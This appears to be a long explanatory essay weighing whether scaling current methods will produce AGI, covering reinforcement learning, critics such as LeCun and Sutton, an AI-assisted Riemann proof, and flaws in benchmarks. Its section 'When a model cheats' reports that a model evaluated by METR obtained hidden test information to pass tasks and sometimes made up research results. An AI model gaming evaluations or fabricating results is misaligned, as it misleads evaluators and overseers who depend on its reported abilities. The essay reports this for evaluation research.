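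In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning. Developers could now scale reinforcement learning and the inference compute spent on each answer, as well as pretraining. The three kinds of scaling help one another, because a better pretrained model makes more correct attempts that can be rewarded, and the rewards train it to use a longer chain of reasoning. The loss figures don't show any of the gain from longer reasoning, because they measure only prediction.

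Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning scales the way pretraining does. He said that scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling adds about the same number of points, and that Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of other tasks. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

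Patel objected that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. This bears on the premise about predictable returns, which rests on published formulas for pretraining but mostly on companies' own claims for reinforcement learning.

How broadly reinforcement learning generalises is also uncertain. Amodei compares its current stage to the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of fiction and did badly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with a plausible price. As companies extend reinforcement learning from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, he expects it to generalise in the same way.

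A critic could say the optimists have changed their claim. In 2023 "scaling" mostly meant larger pretraining runs, and those alone did not produce the next three years of progress. An undated blog post, "AGI, ASI, A*I", asks where the field would be now if people had decided, before reasoning models and tool use, that they needed nothing else. Amodei has a decent answer, since his 2017 document covered more than language models and already allowed for reinforcement learning. But if optimists count every successful new technique as scaling after the fact, no result could count against their view.

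### Weaknesses that went away

Those who hold this view concede that models are still poor at some things, such as deciding which research problems matter. They expect this to change because models have overcome earlier weaknesses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, lists explaining jokes, working out what people are thinking and solving linguistic riddles as skills that models lacked for a time and then acquired. It suggests that "research taste" may be another such skill.

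Anthropic has tried to measure this. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed its models only the session up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview won 64% of the time.

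Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In 127 other cases where the researcher chose well, the models won only about 20% of the time. So the comparison is better evidence that the models were improving than that they had good judgement, and even the evidence of improvement depends on trusting Claude as a judge.

Performance on well-specified work has improved much faster. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

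Anthropic admits that more computing power and data might not be able to produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case the field would need a new idea. It considers this unlikely, because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve. It also argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that models already do well. If models still lacked that judgement, people could supply it while AI did the rest.

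### What they expect, and when

In early 2026 Amodei put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He expected AI to handle software engineering from start to finish within one or two years. On 30 November he wrote that AI could not yet build its own successors without human involvement but might be able to "in the near future" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

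OpenAI's Sam Altman has been more dramatic and less specific. *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported on 2 December that he had predicted the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing known in the universe and would discover new science. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as saying, on a podcast released four days later, that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed threshold or set date. Both men profit from confidence in their products, but both also used these statements to call for limits on AI development.

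The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones more carefully. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought the milestone was likely to be reached in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

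This forecast relies on AI speeding up AI research, which makes the case for present methods easier to defend. Those methods would only have to produce a system good enough at research to find whatever else AGI requires.

The group changed its forecast because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

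Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates how much more productive research labour would have to be to explain the doubling in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. If better algorithms account for the doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms. Under that assumption, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. She suggests about ten times, allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

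Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running page of posts, later offered a different explanation using public scores. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The usual explanation for OpenAI's jump is large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. If so, Anthropic's boost was a one-off, and there is much less reason to expect the acceleration to be self-reinforcing.

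### Forecasts that were too cautious

The optimists' most persuasive evidence is that skeptics' predictions have often been wrong. In December 2023, Patel's Skeptic could point out that GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the problems in SWE-bench, the larger set of software bugs from which SWE-bench Verified comes, and that Claude 2 solved 4.8%. Within two years, models were scoring near the top of the benchmark. Leaked answers explain some of that rise but surely not most of it.

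Even forecasters who expected fast progress have been too cautious. On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best model at the time could complete tasks of about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance of more than about 40.

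Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take a person about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative and that she now expected over 100 hours by the end of the year. She doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check.

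Optimists have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. The scenario had AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, so 75% of its pace is still extremely fast.

The more serious problem with the track record is that much of it concerns software, where a computer can check the work. Amodei's main remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. Patel suggested that anyone who really believed the models generalised would not need to distinguish these from verifiable tasks. Amodei replied that skills were already carrying over from tasks that can be checked to those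 that can't, and that he was almost certain this would continue. If he is wrong, he said, AI will do everything verifiable and only some of the rest.

Past success in closing some gaps can't rule out that others, which are harder to measure, are barely closing. Developers make the fastest progress on abilities they can score, and forecasters track those same abilities, so forecasters would see a long run of closed gaps either way.

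## The case that present methods lack something essential

People who doubt that scaling will produce AGI usually think that current models lack a particular ability and that more training of the same kind won't supply it. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. When asked about the chance that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

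The respondents were not a random sample, and they had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. Reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 were only months old, so some respondents may have considered only larger pretraining runs. The answers also predate AI's achievements in 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now. The reasons for doubt are more useful than the number of doubters, because each reason implies something that current systems should be unable to do.

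### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, which consist of predictable sequences, but that most real-world information is much harder to predict (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). As evidence, he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but that nobody has built a car that can drive itself under all conditions, or a robot that can do a task without training for it.

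A world model predicts what will happen if a system takes a certain action, so the system can compare actions before choosing one. A robot carrying a full glass could work out that a sharp turn would spill the water without predicting every ripple. LeCun thinks it is a mistake to try to predict future video pixel by pixel, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a report from a computer-vision conference in September. His alternative, JEPA, turns what the camera sees into a compact summary and predicts the next summary.

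If LeCun is right, a language model should need far more practice than a person to learn a new physical skill, however well it does on written tests. Researchers could test this by giving a robot that runs on a language model a few hours to learn to use an unfamiliar machine. Skills the robot already had would not be enough to refute him, since its developers may have trained it on thousands of demonstrations.

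The comparison with the teenager is a little unfair, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years watching things move and bumping into them. LeCun would say that this is how people acquire a world model. But his criticism of systems that learn from language alone fits older models better than GPT-6 Astra, which also learned from images and video. People still disagree about whether adding images and video teaches a model enough about cause and effect, and only tests of physical skill can settle that.

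### Learning from less data

Joscha Bach objects that an intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet. A child has encountered something like 100 million words by about age 12, while Astra was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much text.

If the comparison includes what the child sees, the child has had more data than the model, by an estimate LeCun gave in earlier talks. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in around 2 million bytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, compared with about 4 × 10¹³ in 10 trillion tokens of text. However, people born blind grow up with normal intelligence, so the volume of visual data can't be what makes children such good learners.

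Inefficient learning need not prevent AGI. If a company can get enough data, the inefficiency only makes training more expensive. It matters where data is scarce, as with a rare disease or the habits of one small firm. Bach's argument implies that models should do worse than people when both get only a few dozen examples of something truly unfamiliar. The fair test compares people with a trained model that learns from examples in its prompt. Defenders of present methods often liken pretraining to evolution, which also required an enormous amount of experience before any child was born.

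### Learning after deployment

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and another Turing Award winner, thinks the main problem is that models stop learning when their developers release them. After an interview with Sutton, Patel (2025) summarized his position in *Richard Sutton*, writing that a system unable to learn on the job would need a new architecture no matter how much it was scaled. In July 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build AI that learns in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

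Developers have good reasons to freeze a model's weights after training. The same weights store many different pieces of knowledge, and each adjustment during training reflects a mixture of examples, so the model improves on one subject without losing the others. If someone later trains the model on a single example, such as how one company files its invoices, no other examples preserve what it knows about French grammar. Researchers call the resulting damage catastrophic forgetting. Freezing is also practical, because millions of people share one set of weights and a developer would have to keep testing the model after release if it kept changing.

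Some companies do update models after release. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview from 2026, Javed gives the example of Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and makes one update from the whole batch. The size and variety of the batch protect against forgetting. But this doesn't help a user who wants to teach the model something other users don't care about.

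Systems in 2026 mostly rely on text to use information they didn't learn in training. An assistant saves notes about its user, an agent keeps files on a long project, and a model with a long context can reread thousands of pages before it answers. Javed accepts that this text changes what a model does, because the model learned during training to use whatever is in its context. That is enough for many purposes. For example, a model working in a firm's accounts department can look up which client pays in euros and who approves refunds.

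After a year in the same department, a human bookkeeper also has a feel for which figures look wrong. She may not be able to explain it fully, so she may not be able to write all of it down in a file. Javed's own example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Reading the advice "watch your feet" on the first day would have replaced little of that practice.

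Saved examples might carry over some of this, so it isn't clear how much notes leave out. One test would be to give a model and a human newcomer the same job for several months and track their mistakes. If Sutton is right, the model will improve at first, as its notes fill up with facts, and then level off, while the person will keep improving.

Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. Training changes each weight by a small amount:

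Δwᵢ = −αᵢgᵢ

Here gᵢ measures how the model's error changes as weight i increases, and αᵢ is the step size, which sets how far the weight moves. Sutton wants every weight to have its own step size, which the system would also learn. Most step sizes would end up tiny, so a new example would alter only the few weights that needed to change. He would also periodically reset some little-used units to small random weights. Ordinary training adds randomness only at the start, and networks gradually lose their ability to learn as that randomness fades. Sutton's group published this second method, continual backpropagation, in *Nature*.

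Nobody has shown that the combination works in a model the size of Astra. Javed doesn't think a company could add it to an existing model, because the model would have to learn the step sizes along with everything else from the beginning. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Sutton said that he could not yet build the full design for his agent and that AGI might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away, according to 胡 (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*.

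Oak Lab's founders have a deeper reason for wanting systems to keep learning, the "big world hypothesis". They argue that the world is so much more complex than any mind or machine that every system must rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. For the same reason, they reject synthetic data (training material generated by a program) as a way around the limits of the internet. Javed imagines a drone that navigates by echo, like a bat. To generate useful training data for it, someone would first have to know how such a drone should fly.

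Javed's interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that teams of engineers build those simulators and correct them when they are wrong, and that the system should do this itself. He is probably right about the engineers, but that makes his argument about the cost of their labor. The argument becomes much weaker if AI models take over building and correcting simulators.

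### Reliable abstraction

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks learn patterns close to their training examples and do not reliably acquire general rules. If he is right, a model should follow a rule in familiar cases but break it when the words or symbols are unfamiliar. Some critics make the stronger claim that a language model only reproduces statistical patterns on the surface of text. Many people now use the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021, to express this view.

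Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested this strong version in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026). They described invented languages in plain English, without examples, and designed the rules so that a correct answer would look very unlike ordinary text. For every rule, they collected 50 outputs each from GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen both with and without step-by-step reasoning. To check for contamination, they searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

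In one set of tests, the models wrote stories of about 20 sentences. Some prompts asked for an ordinary story. Others listed letter pairs that are rare in English but still asked for a story in English. A third kind presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only repeated the pairs they were shown, the second and third kinds of prompt would produce similar shares of rare pairs. The table gives the median share of rare pairs in the output.

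| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | Pairs presented as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The researchers cleaned the outputs behind the first three rows, for instance by removing extra English. Without cleaning, OLMo's 71% falls to 33%. The difference between Llama's last two results was not statistically significant.

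A model could do well on this test by stringing the listed pairs together, so a good score shows sensitivity to an instruction more than command of a language. The translation tests were harder because they had an answer key. On one, every model came closer to the key than random strings did, and some produced exact matches. On another, whose answers shared no characters with the prompt, only some models beat random strings.

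These results are enough to reject the strong parrot claim, even for models that were already old. Zimmerman and colleagues present them as proof of some abstraction but don't claim human-like understanding. The results don't refute Marcus's claim about reliability, because the same models often got the rules wrong. A proper test of his claim would measure how often current models break a rule they can state correctly.

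### Originality and the Riemann hypothesis

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has long argued that language models recombine what people have written and cannot make large creative leaps. Sutton's 2026 speech *AI Creativity and Discovery* makes a similar point with an old joke about a review of a researcher's work: it is both novel and good, but the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He argues that a model's output can be good when it sticks to its sources, but that its departures from them are random. In Shanghai in July, Sutton said that learning from human data could not generate new knowledge (金, 2026, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板*).

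Mathematical results from autumn 2026 were a hard test of this view. In September OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down, giving infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced a stronger result that needs no outside force. Alpöge also announced that day that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

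The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it roughly as follows. Suppose each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Under the hypothesis, the actual number of primes up to n never differs from the number expected on this assumption by much more than the square root of n.

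Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed and that a second, independently written checker also found no errors.

Claude can't have copied its proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, because nobody had written one. Anthropic says that Claude downloaded 54 papers to make sure an earlier result on the same subject was new. AI companies also don't seem to have picked a famous problem that happened to suit machines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's observation that people had for decades named this problem as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters had expected one in 2035.

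Language models can produce new knowledge, at least when they can try many ideas and check them. It is harder to say whether they "only recombine" older ideas, because human mathematicians also build on earlier work. Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that the proof descends from an argument by the mathematician Stepanov about a related problem. Claude then went far beyond Alpöge's guidance and suggested the length of a chain of constructions central to the argument, a choice Alpöge found astonishing. The basic idea behind Buckmaster's work on fluids also came from people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

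In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that current AI could have found it without Alpöge. Two days after the announcement, he had not heard of any new technique or concept in the proof. That was early to judge, since Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to work out the proof's ideas, and Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

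Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but was useful for little else. The comparison is weak in one respect, since Claude, unlike Deep Blue, is a general-purpose model. His stronger point is that the work depended on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years building, and medicine and business have nothing comparable.

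Sutton's considered position holds up better after the events of the autumn than his remark in Shanghai does. He thinks discovery requires a system to produce varied attempts, evaluate them and keep the best. Training on examples alone provides no evaluation, but he accepts that systems with a clear goal, including AlphaProof and Claude Code, have found things that are both novel and good. A proof search with Lean fits his description. His argument is therefore hard to use against present methods, which have included reinforcement learning and automatic checkers since 2024.

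He thinks AI still lacks the ability to learn how some part of the world works and then plan with that knowledge. In mathematics, the rules are known in advance. In Sequoia Capital's interview, he says that AI has no examples of a system that learns its own model and plans with it, though he allows that there may be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, is one, since it learned models of board games and Atari games and planned with them. Javed makes the more careful claim that no system does this with abstract concepts it discovered for itself.

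People still choose the problems and supply the first strategies, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes. A more direct test of originality would be to train a model only on text written before 1900 and see whether it arrives at the theory of relativity. Success would be very hard to explain as recombining existing ideas, but failure would be weaker evidence that the model lacks originality, since almost every physicist alive in 1900 also failed to find the theory.

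### Could ordinary research supply the missing part?

Defenders of scaling can accept that something is missing and still expect to reach AGI soon. In his interview with Sutton, Patel argued that a language model could be the foundation for a system that learns from experience. OpenAI set a precedent when it made o1 by adding more reinforcement learning to a language model, rather than starting again from a different theory of intelligence. Javed himself says developers could use Oak Lab's methods to train language models, but only new ones.

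Psychologists described catastrophic forgetting in neural networks in 1989, and Javed considers it an algorithmic problem that decades of ordinary research have not yet solved. Javed also thinks the big companies are badly placed to solve it, because a new approach would at first do worse than their existing products. That may be true, but companies can still run experiments on the side, and AI now does a growing share of that work.

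If a company solved the problem in a language model, Sutton could fairly say that an idea had been missing, and Amodei could fairly reply that the field had found it by carrying on as before. Until then, their practical disagreement is over whether to spend the next billion dollars on a larger training run or on a different way to learn.

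## The case that test scores overstate what AI can do

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades rather than years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that new methods, the products companies build with them and the adoption of those products move at different speeds. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, which people often mistake for progress in products. Unlike LeCun and Sutton, they don't base their forecast on an ability that current methods lack.

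*AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of the bar exam, which most American lawyers have to pass before they can practise. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers. But the paper points out that the exam gives too much weight to knowledge of the law and too little to practical skills, which are much harder to test on a computer. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan wrote, "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day." The linguist Emily Bender went further in The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), saying that she knew of no benchmark whose creators had shown that it measured understanding.

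Critics of relying on test scores argue that tests favour tasks that are easy to check, that developers train models towards those tests, and that the hardest parts of a job limit how much AI can speed up the whole job. The last claim would hold even if every score were perfectly accurate.

### What is easy to check is easy to train for

Turning a task into a benchmark requires a precise specification and a program to mark the result. Reinforcement learning requires the same two things. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues conclude in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026) that anything precise enough to test is also precise enough to train for. Some software platforms, such as Harbor, run both the tests and the training. A company can keep the exact test questions out of its training data and still train on many very similar ones.

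Microsoft describes how this might happen in coding. If SWE-bench problems often require a model to understand test fixtures (the prepared data that a project's tests run on), developers will collect more training material about fixtures. The model will then improve faster at understanding fixtures, and at fixing single reported bugs in public projects, than at building features in a company's private code. This is plausible, but Microsoft doesn't measure the difference.

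There is better evidence that benchmarks lean towards tasks whose answers are easy to check. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a key, and 13% used human ratings. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review left out tests that companies released without a conference paper, and it ended before most of the recent tests of agents, so the balance may have improved.

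An average score also doesn't show how dependable a system is. Suppose one agent always succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks and always fails at the other 20, while a second has an 80% chance of success at every task. Both average 80%, but users of the first can learn which tasks not to give it, while users of the second have to check everything. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running each task several times, finding the success rate *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. The first agent gets the maximum score of 1, and the second gets 0.36.

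They combined this with other measures, such as whether an agent copes with reworded instructions and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Across 15 models released over two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. An agent's overall score also drops if it reaches the same correct result by different routes, which an auditor might mind but many users would not. Even so, when an agent fails unpredictably, its users lose time because someone has to look for the failures.

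### The part of the job that is left

Suppose a legal case takes a lawyer 40 hours, and AI can do 36 of those hours' work instantly. The lawyer still has to spend 4 hours negotiating with the other side, so the case goes ten times faster. Making the AI better at its share of the work can't speed up the case any further, because that share already takes no time.

If AI instantly does the tasks that take up a share *p* of a job's time, the job gets faster by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). This is a case of Amdahl's law. A model that can do nine of a job's ten tasks therefore saves little if the tenth takes up most of the week.

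Checking lowers the limit further. If the lawyer spends 6 hours checking the AI's 36 hours of work, the case takes 10 hours and the speed-up falls from ten times to four. A more reliable model could therefore save more time than one with a higher average score.

An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues shows how small the testable part of a task can be. They asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant filling in forms, publishing a privacy policy and going through Apple's review. The agent succeeded at a cost of about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest went on monitoring the app's status. The researchers think a better set-up would have cost far less, but better coding would not have made Apple's review any quicker.

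Making lawyers ten times faster would be an enormous change, so the arithmetic alone doesn't justify expecting small economic effects. The effects would be small only if AI's real share of the work is much lower than the scores suggest, or if the remaining work is slow to shrink. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that change will be slow because companies have to build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation before a new ability affects the economy. They may be right about the next few years. But the same formula implies that the effects would grow very quickly as AI's share of the work approached 100%. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the speed-up from ten times to twenty, and at 99% it reaches a hundred.

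A reader can also accept the essay's claims about tests and reject its claims about the economy. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, grants that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness and that adoption is slow in fields where safety matters. Its author still thinks AI might change human life more than any earlier technology.

### Questions that models have seen before

Contamination raises scores because a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. They searched the web for 513 of the questions and counted a question as contaminated if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this test, 13.8%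 were contaminated.

A question can be on the web without a model having learned it, so the researchers also hid one wrong answer to each question and asked six models to supply it. Five models reproduced the exact wording for 13% to 21% of the questions. A model that can often do this was probably trained on the exam, although some wrong answers are easy to guess from the other options.

Neither result shows how much contamination raised the scores. Reddy and Karmakar estimate 4 percentage points, but they calculated this by multiplying the models' accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring it. In a more useful experiment, they reworded 100 questions in two ways while keeping the answers the same. One version paraphrased the question, and the other referred to things indirectly, as a question might call Napoleon "the emperor who lost at Waterloo."

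| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase | Indirect wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| **Average** | **61.5%** | **56.4%** | **54.5%** |

The average fell by about 5 points with the paraphrases and 7 points with the indirect wording, though the paper's breakdown by subject implies a larger drop of 11.5 points for the indirect wording. Contamination may not explain all of this, because indirect wording makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen it. With only 100 questions, each model's score could easily be 5 points off by chance. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the drop may be different for current ones, although OpenAI's audit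 of SWE-bench Verified suggests that contamination still occurs.

### Wrong answers and worn-out tests

Errors in the answer key usually lower scores. If the key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that knows everything should get 95%. In coding, automated tests that reject correct fixes have the same effect. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found serious flaws in problems that made up 16% of the whole benchmark.

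But a model that has seen the expected answer to a flawed question can pass where an honest solver would fail. If about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, as OpenAI estimated, at least 10 points of the leading score of 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of those tasks may instead have had tests that were too lenient, but those points would still be poor evidence of skill.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that 40 had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers, contamination, ambiguous questions and unstable scoring.

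They mainly studied saturation. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance. If the result is *R*, the benchmark's saturation index is e^(−*R*²), which gets close to 1 as the gap disappears. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high or very high saturation.

The figure of nearly half depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues count questions. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treat a benchmark of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. If the best model scores 90% on a 500-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 86%, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 2 points and an index of 0.02, which means the benchmark still separates the models well. Counting the 500 questions as about 22 raises the standard error to nearly 10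 points and the index to 0.84. When they used the full number of questions instead, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but only 18% remained in the same category of saturation. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of nearly half.

When every leading model gets 95% on a test of school arithmetic, the test is saturated and can no longer show which model is best, or how much better the next one is. Saturation doesn't inflate scores the way contamination does, since the models may all be good at school arithmetic. But people then read meaning into tiny differences that could be due to chance. Only 16% of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

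### Thin evidence of validity

Only 53.4% of those 445 benchmarks came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to measure. Even a suggestion from a benchmark's creators that their design captured what users wanted better than earlier ones counted as evidence. Just 31.2% were compared with a more realistic setting.

About a fifth of benchmark creators also didn't define what they were measuring, and nearly half of the definitions that others gave were contested. Convenience shaped the choice of questions too. For example, some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A good score therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

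A test can be valid even when evidence of its validity is missing. *Measuring what Matters* looks closely at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judges it a generally valid test of that subject. People go wrong when they take a good score as proof of "logical reasoning" in general.

### When a model cheats

The result of METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how the evaluators counted cheating (METR, 2026). METR tried to measure the length of the software tasks that the model could complete half the time. It used more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026).

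METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In some cases, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

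None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving it out loses information about the tasks that matter most for a strong model. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might have scored differently with a different prompt.

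METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that Sol was probably not far ahead of other models. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. In documentation quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges that the model sometimes cheated and made up research results.

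Evaluators can only correct for the cheating they detect. If METR had recorded only whether each attempt passed, its estimate would have been more than 270 hours, and it might have taken that as a sign of a huge advance.

### What the scores can still tell

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and that they have driven progress despite their flaws. In 2012, for example, a neural network easily beat other programs at classifying pictures in the ImageNet benchmark. That result persuaded many researchers to take up the approach behind today's AI.

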